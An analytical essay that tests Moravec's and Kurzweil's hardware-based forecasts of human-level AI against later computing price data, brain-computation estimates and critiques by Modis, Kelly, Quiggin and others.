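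The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early events were chosen arbitrarily. An author can count the Cambrian explosion as one milestone or several, and each choice changes the gaps on either side. Kurzweil's answer was to combine lists by other people, fifteen of them in the book, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed on details, such as whether the Cambrian explosion took 10 million years or 25 million, but together they produced the same downward trend.

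The lists show that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern, but their authors all lived at about the same time, and people usually divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. Suppose a historian names one milestone from a billion years ago, another from 100 million years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps, 900 million years, then 90 million and so on, form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, but the historian may simply have chosen one event from each tenfold step in age. Fifteen historians with this habit would agree with one another whatever the real pace of change had been.

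The way the chart measures time adds to the effect. The next milestone on a list must have happened before the list was written, so a milestone from 50 years ago cannot have a gap of more than 50 years after it, and points near the present have to be low. This limit does not force the whole chart to slope, since milestones spaced evenly every 100 million years would form a level line until close to the present. Life on Earth did go a very long time without anything most people would call a milestone, so some of the acceleration is probably real. But the chart does not show how much of it comes from the habits of the people who made the lists.

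Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technological change, had published a similar analysis before Kurzweil's book. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined twelve sources with a list of his own into a set of "canonical milestones". The dates are usually averages of clustered events, which hides some of the disagreement between the lists. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalled that BBC producers had found even his own papers too speculative. He accused Kurzweil of failing to define terms precisely, check data or estimate uncertainties. He read the milestones as following an S-curve, with the pace of change peaking around 1990, whereas Kurzweil saw change speeding up over much the same history.

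### Why "now" always looks special

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made a more general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. The last point on Kurzweil's milestone chart was about 30 years before the book. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it seemed to put the singularity there too. Kelly argued that the same thing would happen whenever the chart was drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800 and measured every milestone's age from that year, his line would have pointed to a singularity in 1800. The older milestones would barely have moved, since two centuries make no visible difference to the age of the first animals, and Franklin would have filled the right-hand end with inventions from his own century.

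Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was invalid. He said a straight line can be extended when the years are evenly spaced along the bottom of the chart, as they are on his computing chart, but not when they are on a logarithmic scale. He was correct, because on such a scale the distance from 100 years ago to 10 years ago is the same as from 10 years to one year, and from one year to about five weeks. The present is therefore infinitely far to the right, and no line can reach it. Kurzweil said the only point of the chart Drum had extended was to show acceleration.

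This reply also limits what the chart can support. If the line is taken literally, each gap between milestones is the same fraction of the time remaining before the present, so infinitely many milestones must occur before the day the author wrote. That would put the singularity within Kurzweil's own lifetime rather than in 2045. The milestones therefore cannot date the singularity, and they do not support the forecast of 2023 either.

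They also fit poorly with another of his claims, that the pace of change doubles every decade. He used this to predict that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice that rate, it contains 20 years of progress, the second contains 40, and the tenth contains 10,240, for a total of 20,460. But the same rule implies that the pace was about a thousand times slower in 1900 and about 10^30 times slower in the year 1000, too slow for almost anything to have happened. Either the doubling became much faster over time, or the rule applies only to the recent past.

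Kelly made the same objection to ordinary exponential charts, where it concerns how the curve looks. On an ordinary scale, an exponential seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge, and Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching this "knee of the curve". The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) pointed out that an exponential has no knee. It quoted Jurvetson's observation that if someone draws the chart again five years later, the bend appears five years later too. Kelly used drawings by Philip Winston to show this. A stretch of curve that looks vertical on one chart lies almost flat on the next, which covers ten more years.

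Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but he argued that some points on it matter more because of their effects on the world. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. When it grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three doublings took the network from 10 million machines to 80 million and changed the lives of ordinary people.

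A hardware-parity chart uses this kind of outside mark. The brain estimate stays at 10^16 whenever someone draws the chart, so the crossing date does not depend on when the author is writing. Kelly's objection is strong against the milestone chart and the knee, but it does not affect the crossing date of 2023. He narrowed the objection in a 2026 discussion of the essay, where he agreed with a reader that he had confused exponential growth with a sudden change in how the world works. He accepted that such a change could happen at any time.

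### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis's main objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Rabbits multiply until they run out of food, and their numbers then level off in an S-curve. In the standard form, the logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has already reached. An S-curve and an exponential that begin together are related by a simple rule:

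S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 − (share of the ceiling reached)

When the quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 1% below the exponential, although a hundredfold increase is still to come. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, with a tenfold increase left, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below, with one doubling left. With errors of up to a factor of two, as in Moravec's speed figures, a few points on a chart could not show the ceiling until growth was nearly over. A long series can show it somewhat earlier, because random errors partly cancel, but data from the first 1% of an S-curve contain almost no information about where it ends.

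Modis nevertheless tried to estimate the ceiling in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He took Kurzweil's knee to be the point where an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential. This happens at roughly a tenth of the ceiling, so he concluded that only about a tenfold increase remained. For computing power per dollar that would be 3.3 doublings, whereas Kurzweil needed about 18 after 2005. But Kurzweil meant the point where people begin to notice a trend, not where growth begins to slow. His curve also bent upward on a logarithmic scale, which a logistic curve never does. The tenfold limit depends on Modis's definition of the knee, not on any slowdown in the fall of computer prices. Computing power per dollar later grew far more than tenfold, though much more slowly than Kurzweil's formula required.

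Kurzweil accepted that every technology follows an S-curve, but argued that as one nears its limit, researchers come under pressure to find the next, so the overall trend is a chain of S-curves. Jurvetson gives the same account, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* reaches a similar conclusion from research on many industries, where short stretches often look like S-curves but the long record does not. Kurzweil's evidence was four transitions between five technologies. A successor was ready each time, but this had not been guaranteed, and he could not know whether the fifth transition would come in time.

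Kurzweil thought $1,000 of computing might not need a successor to flat chips to match the human brain. He pointed out in 2007 that the chip industry's plans ran to 2020, and he expected flat chips to be powerful enough by then to simulate every region of the brain for that price. His predictions for later dates, up to 2049, did need a successor. He was confident that physics allowed one, and calculated that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits could be 100 billion times more powerful than his estimate for the brain. This was a calculation of what might be possible, without a price or delivery date.

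Any forecast that extends a line through time could also be wrong if production slows. A later study by members of Nagy's group compared Moore's law with Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. MIT News' *how to predict the progress of technology* quotes an outside engineer who found it surprising that the two fitted past data equally well. They are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, because total output then doubles at regular intervals. If production slows, costs keep falling on schedule under Moore's law. Under Wright's law they fall more slowly, and the crossing date depends on how many chips people buy.

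## What happened to the price of computing after 2004

The price curve was the only part of a hardware-parity chart that its makers had measured, and it can now be checked against later data. Kurzweil had attributed half of the 1990s growth in computing power per dollar to faster transistors. That gain largely ended around 2004, while transistor counts kept rising. By his reasoning, computing power per dollar should then have doubled about every two years instead of every year. Later measurements are close to that, though the figure depends a good deal on which chips one counts and how.

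### Why clock speeds stalled

An internal clock sets the pace at which a processor works. The economist William Nordhaus collected clock speeds along with prices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). The median machine in his data ran at 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s and 1.8 billion from 2000 to 2006. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004. The fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 billion in 2024, when they would have reached about a trillion at the earlier rate of growth.

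The obstacle was heat. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, and its power consumption is roughly:

power = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch moves, V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast:

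power per transistor = (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The transistor's area also shrinks by a factor of k², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This is called Dennard scaling. With k at about 1.4, each new generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area, each about 1.4 times as fast, and ran no hotter. Designers gained further speed by splitting instructions into shorter steps.

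The scheme depends on lowering the voltage every time. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and engineers who lower the supply voltage must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But some current leaks even when the transistor is off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold each time the threshold drops by a tenth of a volt. For decades the leakage was too small to matter. By the early 2000s it was a large part of a chip's power consumption, and supply voltages stopped falling at around one volt.

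If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor by a factor of k and running it k times faster leaves its power consumption unchanged. The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, so the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k², which means it doubles with each generation. Even at a fixed clock speed, it rises by a factor of k. Manufacturers were already close to the limit of what a fan could cool. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned successor to the Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two or more processors, called cores.

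### Why more cores did not help every program equally

Ten cores can do ten times as much arithmetic as one, but only if there is work for all of them at the same time. Many programs contain steps that need the result of the step before. If a fraction p of the work can be shared among n cores and the rest has to run on one, the gain in speed is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, says that the part of a program that can't be split among cores limits how much faster extra cores can make it. With ten cores, a program that can split 90% of its work runs 5.3 times as fast as on one core, and a program that can split half runs only 1.8 times as fast. With unlimited cores, they would run 10 times and 2 times as fast.

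A chart of peak operations per second shows a tenfold gain for the ten-core chip in both cases. Before 2004, a higher point on the chart usually meant that existing programs ran faster, but afterwards it often meant that they would run faster only if someone could rewrite them. Moravec had run into this problem in 1992, when his mapping program gained little from a Connection Machine's 4,096 processors.

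Amdahl's law does little to limit vision programs and neural networks. A program can look for edges in every patch of an image at once, and a neural network mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, which can be done almost entirely in parallel. Graphics processors, or GPUs, suit this work because they contain thousands of small arithmetic units, originally meant for computing pixel colours. The later part of the price curve therefore depends on chips that are very good value for AI but much less so for tasks like running a spreadsheet.

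### What the price studies measured

Nordhaus estimated the cost of carrying out standard tasks on 253 devices from 1850 to 2006. At continuously compounded rates, the cost of a computation fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980, so computing power per dollar doubled every 1.9 years. After 1980 it fell by 64% a year, a doubling every 13 months. The decline was somewhat slower after 1995 than in the decade before, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in his estimates. His data end two years after clock speeds stalled, too early to show any effect.

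How fast computing got cheaper depends on what is measured. From 1990 to 2004 the American government's price index for personal computers fell by 28.6% a year relative to other prices, equivalent to halving every 2.4 years. Nordhaus's price of computing power fell twice as fast over nearly the same period. Part of the difference is that the price of a computer also covers a disk, a case and software, which get cheaper more slowly. Nordhaus mentions a Pentium 4 that cost $218 in late 2005, inside a Dell computer that cost $809.

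AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* uses an earlier edition of Nordhaus's figures to estimate a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling every 1.2 years. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, used about the same rate for her projections. She also estimated the then-current price of a billion floating-point operations per second at $3, and judged this consistent with Moravec's graph, which implies about $1 for 2015.

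On a chart that covers many powers of ten, they are. But Grace tested the height of the curve in 2015, not its slope. Moravec's last machine, the Gateway of 1997, provided 119 MIPS per $1,000. Grace's price, converted back into MIPS, is about 630,000 per $1,000. That is 12.4 doublings in 18 years, or one every 17 months. Moravec had given a doubling time of 12 months for the late 1990s, and the rate in Grace's projections was also a little faster than one doubling every 17 months.

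Her $3 was also far above the lowest price available. In 2016 Nvidia's Titan X graphics card ran at 11 trillion operations per second and cost $1,200, or 11 cents per billion operations per second. For a program that can use a graphics card, computing was about 27 times cheaper than she had assumed.

The research organisation Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. According to a summary by Hyperbolic, a cloud-computing company, their operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for those offering the best value at any given time.

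Epoch AI's newest series weights each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Until mid-2024 it grew by only 6% a year, because most of the money went on a single Nvidia chip, the H100, at a nearly constant price. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over. Three years with one big change of generation are weak evidence of a trend, but performance per dollar also doubled about every 1.7 years between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, which offers about 37 times as much.

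| Data | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, computers of all kinds | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus, computers of all kinds | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs common in AI research | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Progress since 2004 has clearly been slower than in the 1980s and 1990s, but about as fast as in the decades before 1980. In hindsight, the yearly doubling that both chart makers saw when they wrote their best-known works looks unusually fast.

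### Which chip, which numbers, which price

Some of the spread in the table comes from the way computers store numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch AI's data for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits. Neural networks usually work well with 16 bits or fewer, and multipliers for these shorter numbers take up much less space on a chip. As manufacturers gave more space to these small multipliers, the price of AI calculations fell faster than the 32-bit series shows. For its newest series, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a quadrillion 16-bit operations per second counts the same as two quadrillion 8-bit ones. A chip therefore can't rank higher just because its maker advertises a less precise format.

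The choice of chip can affect performance per dollar more than years of progress do. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 18 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H20, a restricted model for the Chinese market. At a doubling every 1.7 years, an improvement that large would take about seven years. Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI values Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin.

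All these series use purchase prices. A customer who rents also pays for electricity, cooling, the building and the owner's profit. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used constantly for three years costs its owner 99 cents an hour before those are added, and twice as much per hour of use if it is idle half the time. Rents can also rise when chips are scarce, even if new chips cost the same. Grace used hourly prices because she wanted to compare the price of computing with wages. At her 2015 rate, enough hardware to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cost $3 an hour, and enough to match Kurzweil's estimate cost $1,000.

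### Moravec's revision of 2009

Grace also reported that by 2009 Moravec had lengthened his forecast to another 20 or 30 years, seemingly because cost reductions had slowed since 1990. She knew of no evidence for such a slowdown. Moravec's forecast appears in an update of *Rise of the Robots*, which *Scientific American* printed in 2008 and put online in 2009, and the update does contain the statement about slower cost reductions.

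Moravec's original 1999 version gave the wait as 30 or 40 years, which put the arrival of the machines between 2029 and 2039. The second version, counted from its own date, put it between 2028 and 2038. Moravec had therefore already moved his forecast past the 2020s, the decade he gave in his 1998 paper, by the end of 1999. His sentence also described the price and size of the computers that control robots, which had stopped falling at the end of the big freeze, and not the cost of a calculation.

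His figures still contained a slowdown, though he did not point it out. The 1999 article cites an Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at more than 500 MIPS, and the update cites one that cost $1,099 and ran at about 10,000. Computing power per dollar therefore rose 29-fold in eight or nine years, which is 4.9 doublings, or one every 20 to 22 months. Two laptops from one manufacturer are weak evidence, but the growth between them was much slower than the yearly doubling that both editions report for the 1990s.

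The update raised some targets lower on the scale but left the human mark at 100 million MIPS. In 1999 Moravec thought that 1,000 MIPS, which he equated with a guppy's brain, would be enough to guide a utility robot reliably. By 2008 he had raised the guppy figure to 10,000 MIPS, and the figure for the lizard-like robots he expected by 2010 from 5,000 to 20,000.

In *Watson and the future of AI*, Moravec (2011) wrote that several extrapolations pointed to about 30 more years before robots would see as well as people, and that the easier parts of AI would be solved by then. That would be around 2041, almost the same as the 2040 he had given for a robot with human intellect in both editions of the article.

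### What $1,000 bought at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^15 for $1,000. Dividing by the number of bits in each number gives 8.8 × 10^13 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10^14 with 8-bit numbers. These are upper limits, since some chips reach their highest rate of bit-operations in only one format.

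Dividing by 32 would be misleading because AI chips have comparatively little hardware for 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. Its RTX 5090, a gaming card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, is rated at about 105 trillion, so it provides about 20 times as much of this arithmetic per dollar.

| Hardware | Format | Operations per second per $1,000 | Share of Moravec's 10^14 | Share of Kurzweil's 10^16 |
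|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $26,000 | 32-bit | 2.6 × 10^12 | 3% | 0.03% |
| RTX 5090 at launch price | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 52% | 0.5% |
| Average AI chip sold | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | 88% | 0.9% |
| Average AI chip sold | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 180% | 1.8% |
| TPU v6e at Google's cost | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 450% | 4.5% |

The fourth column treats one instruction as one operation. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a formula to real computers instead, which Grace quotes:

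MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

MFLOPS are millions of FLOP/s. By this formula Moravec's estimate comes to only 3 × 10^13, and every row except the H100's passes it.

Two other corrections roughly cancel out. Moravec's $1,000 was in 1997 dollars, worth about $2,000 in 2025, which doubles the computing power his buyer can afford. But the prices here are for a card or chip alone, and if that is half the cost of a working computer, it cancels the gain. The speeds are a larger source of uncertainty because they are all theoretical peaks. Moravec took his recent MIPS figures from test programs, and real software on an AI chip can run far below the chip's peak speed.

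It isn't obvious which row makes the fairest comparison. Nordhaus explains that Moravec's formula for rating computers assumed 32-bit words, which is a reason to use the rows for 32-bit arithmetic. But Moravec's brain estimate came from programs that find edges in an image, and a point in an image rarely needs more than about eight bits, so low precision seems good enough for what those programs did.

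Moravec's hardware forecast holds up well. At 18 months per doubling, his 1998 data had pointed to reaching his target in 2026. At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of the average AI chip was within a factor of two of that target, above or below it depending on the number format. The line on his graph was more optimistic, reaching the human level around 2020. His forecast looks better partly because the chart now counts multiplications that are useful for a narrower range of programs, instead of general-purpose instructions.

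Kurzweil's hardware forecast does much worse and looks 12 to 19 years too early. His 2005 book gave 2023 for a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain, and his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) still gave "around 2020". Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) put the book's forecast at about 20 years. At the end of 2025, that much computing power, 10^16 operations per second, cost about $57,000 with 8-bit numbers and $114,000 with 16-bit numbers. Reaching $1,000 would take 5.8 or 6.8 more doublings in computing per dollar. At one doubling every 1.7 years, the price reaches $1,000 in 2035 or 2037. At one every 2.5 years, the rate in the longer GPU series, it does so in 2040 or 2042.

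His higher brain estimate explains only part of that. His formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 operations per second per $1,000 for the end of 2025, which is 600 to 1,300 times what the average AI chip delivered. Under the formula, computing would have passed the actual 2025 level by 2016 or 2017. The gap is also growing, because the formula now requires computing per dollar to double every 11 months.

### Twenty-three years late, or still on course?

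Filip Piekniewski's *Singularity missed* puts Kurzweil's error at 23 years or more. This is slightly longer than the hardware delay, but Piekniewski reached the figure differently. He calls the Moore's law part of the chart "not disputable" and objects to the brains marked on it. On Kurzweil's chart, $1,000 would buy the capability of an insect brain in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower and return to its hive, yet in 2024 the military drones in Ukraine still needed a human at the controls. Piekniewski added those 23 years to Kurzweil's date for human-level machines, which moved it to the late 2040s at the earliest.

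This argument gets the hardware backwards. The price curve is disputable, and its prediction was wrong by a factor of several hundred, but hardware to match an insect's brain has long been available. Kurzweil's formula gives about 4.5 × 10^9 operations per second for 2001, and $1,000 now buys more than ten thousand times as much. If drones still cannot do what a bee does, slow progress in price-performance is not the reason. The 23 years reflect a delay in software or an error in the brain estimate, and nothing in the argument shows that human abilities would be delayed by the same amount. An army may also keep a person at the controls for reasons unrelated to what the machine could do alone.

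Jurvetson reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, when he presented his updated version of the chart as a double exponential that had held for over 120 years. He said computing power per dollar had doubled every year for the last 35 years, but that rate does not match the prices. If it had doubled every year from Moravec's Gateway onward, $1,000 would have bought about 3 × 10^16 operations per second by 2025, a few hundred times more than it actually did.

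A miss of this size is hard to see on the chart for two reasons. Each division on the vertical axis is a factor of 100, so a thousandfold shortfall takes up only a division and a half on a scale with about ten. The newest points also come from a different kind of machine. Jurvetson moved from general-purpose processors to Nvidia's graphics cards and then to chips such as Tesla's D1 and Google's TPUs, which the companies built for their own use. Google had not published its costs, so he had to estimate them. Each step is reasonable for someone interested in neural networks, but the last few points don't show what a member of the public could buy for $1,000.

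Kurzweil's later description of the trend as a plain exponential is easier to defend. Growth from 2000 at the twentieth century's average rate would reach 1.4 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000 at the end of 2025. The average AI chip delivers about six times that at 16-bit precision, but less than a thousandth of what his formula predicts.

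## Computers passed the brain estimates and human-level AI did not follow, 2005 to 2012

Moravec's and Kurzweil's best-known dates were for a $1,000 computer, but the world's fastest machines reached the same speeds much sooner. In October 2005 Bostrom added a postscript to his 1997 paper, reporting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. That was above Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. He also wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. By March 2008 Bostrom saw somewhat more interest in such research but still no major breakthrough, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

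Computers passed the lower brain estimate within the window of 2004 to 2008 that Bostrom had calculated. The record had stood at 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997, so it doubled 7.4 times in just under eight years, or once every 12.6 months, which is close to the faster of his two rates.

### What the crossing refuted

Blue Gene/L disproved the simplest reading of the charts, that human-level AI would appear as soon as any computer was as powerful as a brain. Moravec never held that view. He wrote in 1998 that supercomputers a decade later would be more than powerful enough to mimic a human mind, but that their owners would still use them for physics and mathematics. Both predictions were correct. Blue Gene/L ran simulations for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and nobody used it to try to build a human-level AI.

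Ordinary AI researchers did not have computers that powerful. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^10 operations per second in 2005, which was 1/2,000 of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom's forecast had not been proved wrong either, since he had allowed up to ten years for researchers to get access to machines with brain-level power and did not expect the necessary neuroscience before 2012.

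But Bostrom had blamed AI's early failures on weak computers and expected this cause to disappear once human-equivalent hardware existed. If Moravec's estimate was right, that hardware arrived in 2005. Anyone who still wanted to use the charts had to consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true: the estimate was too low, nobody knew how to write the software, or producing an intelligent program takes far more computing than running one.

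### Was the brain estimate too low?

Bostrom's 2005 postscript discusses the Blue Brain project, which IBM and the Brain Mind Institute at EPFL, a Swiss university, had started in May of that year. They planned to copy a neocortical column, a small cylinder of the brain's outer layer, within two or three years. Their model would have 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels, joined by 10 million to 100 million synapses, and would run in real time on a computer doing 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a whole brain, which was 200 times his own upper estimate and 77,000 times the speed of Blue Gene/L.

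His result depends on the number of neurons:

22.8 × 10^12 ÷ 10,000 neurons = 2.28 × 10^9 operations per second for each neuron

Multiplying by 10 billion neurons gives his figure. The original paper uses 100 billion for the brain, which would make the answer 2.3 × 10^20. He may have counted only the cortex, which holds a minority of the brain's neurons.

Bostrom treated the Blue Brain figure as a possible upper limit on the computing needed for thought. If a simulation this detailed could think, no more computing than this would be necessary. A much smaller amount might be enough, because neuroscientists' simulations include details of real cells that may make no difference to thought.

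The evidence for a low estimate came from software in which researchers had reproduced the early stages of hearing. Scaling up from that software gave 10^14 operations per second for the brain, the same as Moravec's figure from the retina. The agreement partly answers Sandberg's complaint that the retina might be a poor sample of the brain, though early hearing is also a sensory system that evolution has had a long time to optimise.

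The fullest set of higher figures came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked what it would take to scan a particular brain and build a software model that would behave in essentially the same way, which depends on how much detail the model needs. The table gives some of their levels of detail, with the earliest year in which they thought $1 million would buy enough computing power for each. They made one projection from ordinary computers, whose power per dollar they expected to grow tenfold every 6.4 years, and another from supercomputers, with a tenfold gain every 3.7 years. The third column gives the dates when a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough, calculated from Moravec's 1997 data assuming a doubling every 18 months.

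| What the program reproduces | Operations per second | $1,000, from Moravec's data | $1 million, ordinary computers | $1 million, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of groups of neurons (Moravec) | 10^14 | 2026 | – | – |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2031 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Each neuron's pulses | 10^18 | 2046 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2066 | 2068 | 2033 |
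| Chemistry within each neuron | 10^25 | 2081 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 2171 | 2201 | 2111 |

The workshop's participants considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible levels, according to AI Impacts (2015). The dates for those three levels span 35 years in the third column. Kurzweil's view that such errors shift the date only a little is fair for a factor of ten, but moving from Moravec's estimate to one based on the electrical activity of every neuron delays the date by forty years.

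The numbers in the entry for neurons' pulses are also inconsistent. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10^19, but they give the total as 10^18. Using the higher number would delay the date by 3.7 years on their fast trend and 6.4 years on their slow one.

Actual prices have ended up between the two trends. At the end of 2025, $1 million spent on average AI chips bought about 9 × 10^16 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That is roughly 30 times what the trend for ordinary computers implied, and several hundred times less than what the supercomputer trend implied. If the amount doubles every 1.7 years, $1 million would buy 10^18 operations per second in about 2032. Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated the improvement, noting that cheap graphics chips might increase computing power per dollar by several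 orders of magnitude if a brain emulation could run on them.

They also collected other people's estimates, which run from 10^12 operations per second, the low end of Merkle's retina-based range, to 10^28, from a calculation that treats the microtubules inside neurons as computing elements. The range spans 53 doublings, or 80 years at 18 months per doubling. AI Impacts warned that some of these figures do not look credible even at first sight, so the serious estimates differ by less than the full range suggests.

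Psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate of human memory weakens Moravec's check based on memory. Landauer estimated from experiments on learning that people take in about two bits a second while awake and end up with about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, after forgetting. Moravec had assumed 100 million megabytes. At his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, Landauer's figure implies a brain worth 125 MIPS, slightly more than Moravec's estimate for a housefly. Human memory surely needs more storage than the facts people can recall in experiments, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 800,000, so the memory check can support almost any figure.

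Later estimates moved back towards Moravec's. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared narrow AI programs with brain areas that do similar work and concluded that computers running at 10^15 operations per second exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. For a 2020 Open Philanthropy report, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and another, like Moravec's, scales up from a brain region whose job programs can already do. Carlsmith put the likely requirement between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

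At 18 months per doubling, computers would take 20 years to cross Carlsmith's main range, and Moravec's estimate is near the lower end. Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 delays Moravec's crossing date by only five years. That delay hardly helps to explain why no supercomputer ran human-level AI, because Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, reached 10^15 in 2008. Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 in 2011. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) reports that the fastest supercomputer ten years later ran at 4.9 × 10^17, which is above even Bostrom's upper estimate.

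Underestimates of the computing needed for human-level AI can explain a delay of decades only if the true requirement is close to the estimates for brain emulation. Those estimates are for copying a brain in detail, and engineers who understood what each part of the brain does could manage with much less computing. The amount AI needs therefore depends partly on how well researchers know how to write the software.

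### Was software the obstacle?

Small animals help separate the limits of hardware from the limits of knowledge. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that modest computer clusters were already powerful enough to simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, down to the electrical activity in separate compartments of each neuron. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Yet nobody had produced a working emulation of one, even of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists had published in 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that researchers still knew little about the networks in even modestly complex brains.

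This is the best evidence from the period that a lack of knowledge was holding researchers back, because their computers were powerful enough and they still did not get the result. It applies only to emulation, though, and engineers might build an intelligent program without copying an animal. Nobody had even a rough measure of progress on that route. Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had a well-defined goal, but that AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success".

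Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, had made the same complaint about software before Blue Gene/L. In his 2000 essay *One Half of a Manifesto*, he argued that programmers had not learned to write much better software as computers got faster. Instead, programs had become slower and more bloated, using up the added computing power. Users could see this in their word processors, but office software is a poor guide to AI. Companies accepted wasteful programs because they were cheaper to write. Moravec had pointed out that a vision researcher, by contrast, could use a hundred times the computing power to test far more hypotheses about each image.

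The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, raised a different problem when he reviewed Kurzweil's book for the blog Crooked Timber. He took Moore's law seriously and saw no sign that progress in computing was slowing noticeably, but he doubted how much difference the extra computing would make. Some problems, such as weather forecasting, eventually reach a point where each equal step in performance requires multiplying the computation. In the simplest case:

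performance = a × log2(computing power)

Here a is the gain from each doubling of computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, performance rises by a every two years, so exponential growth on the price chart produces linear growth in results. Quiggin called such problems polynomial. A reader pointed out that polynomial problems are the easier kind, because the computing power they need grows much more slowly, and Quiggin agreed to fix the wording, which does not affect the argument.

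Moravec's own evidence fits this formula. Chess programs had gained about 80 rating points each time the number of moves they could search doubled. They improved steadily for four decades, with no sudden jump at any particular speed. If general intelligence grows in the same way, nothing special should happen when a computer passes the brain estimate. The formula does not rule out human-level AI, since steady improvement would still reach it, as it did in chess.

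Quiggin also considered how demand would respond to cheaper computing. If the price halves and people buy more than twice as much, the elasticity of demand is above one and total spending on computing rises. If they buy less than twice as much, the elasticity is below one and spending falls. With high elasticity, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and economic growth approaches the pace of Moore's law. With low elasticity, computers go on doing mostly what they do now, at almost no cost. Quiggin thought the elasticity had been slightly above one. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out a great acceleration in growth.

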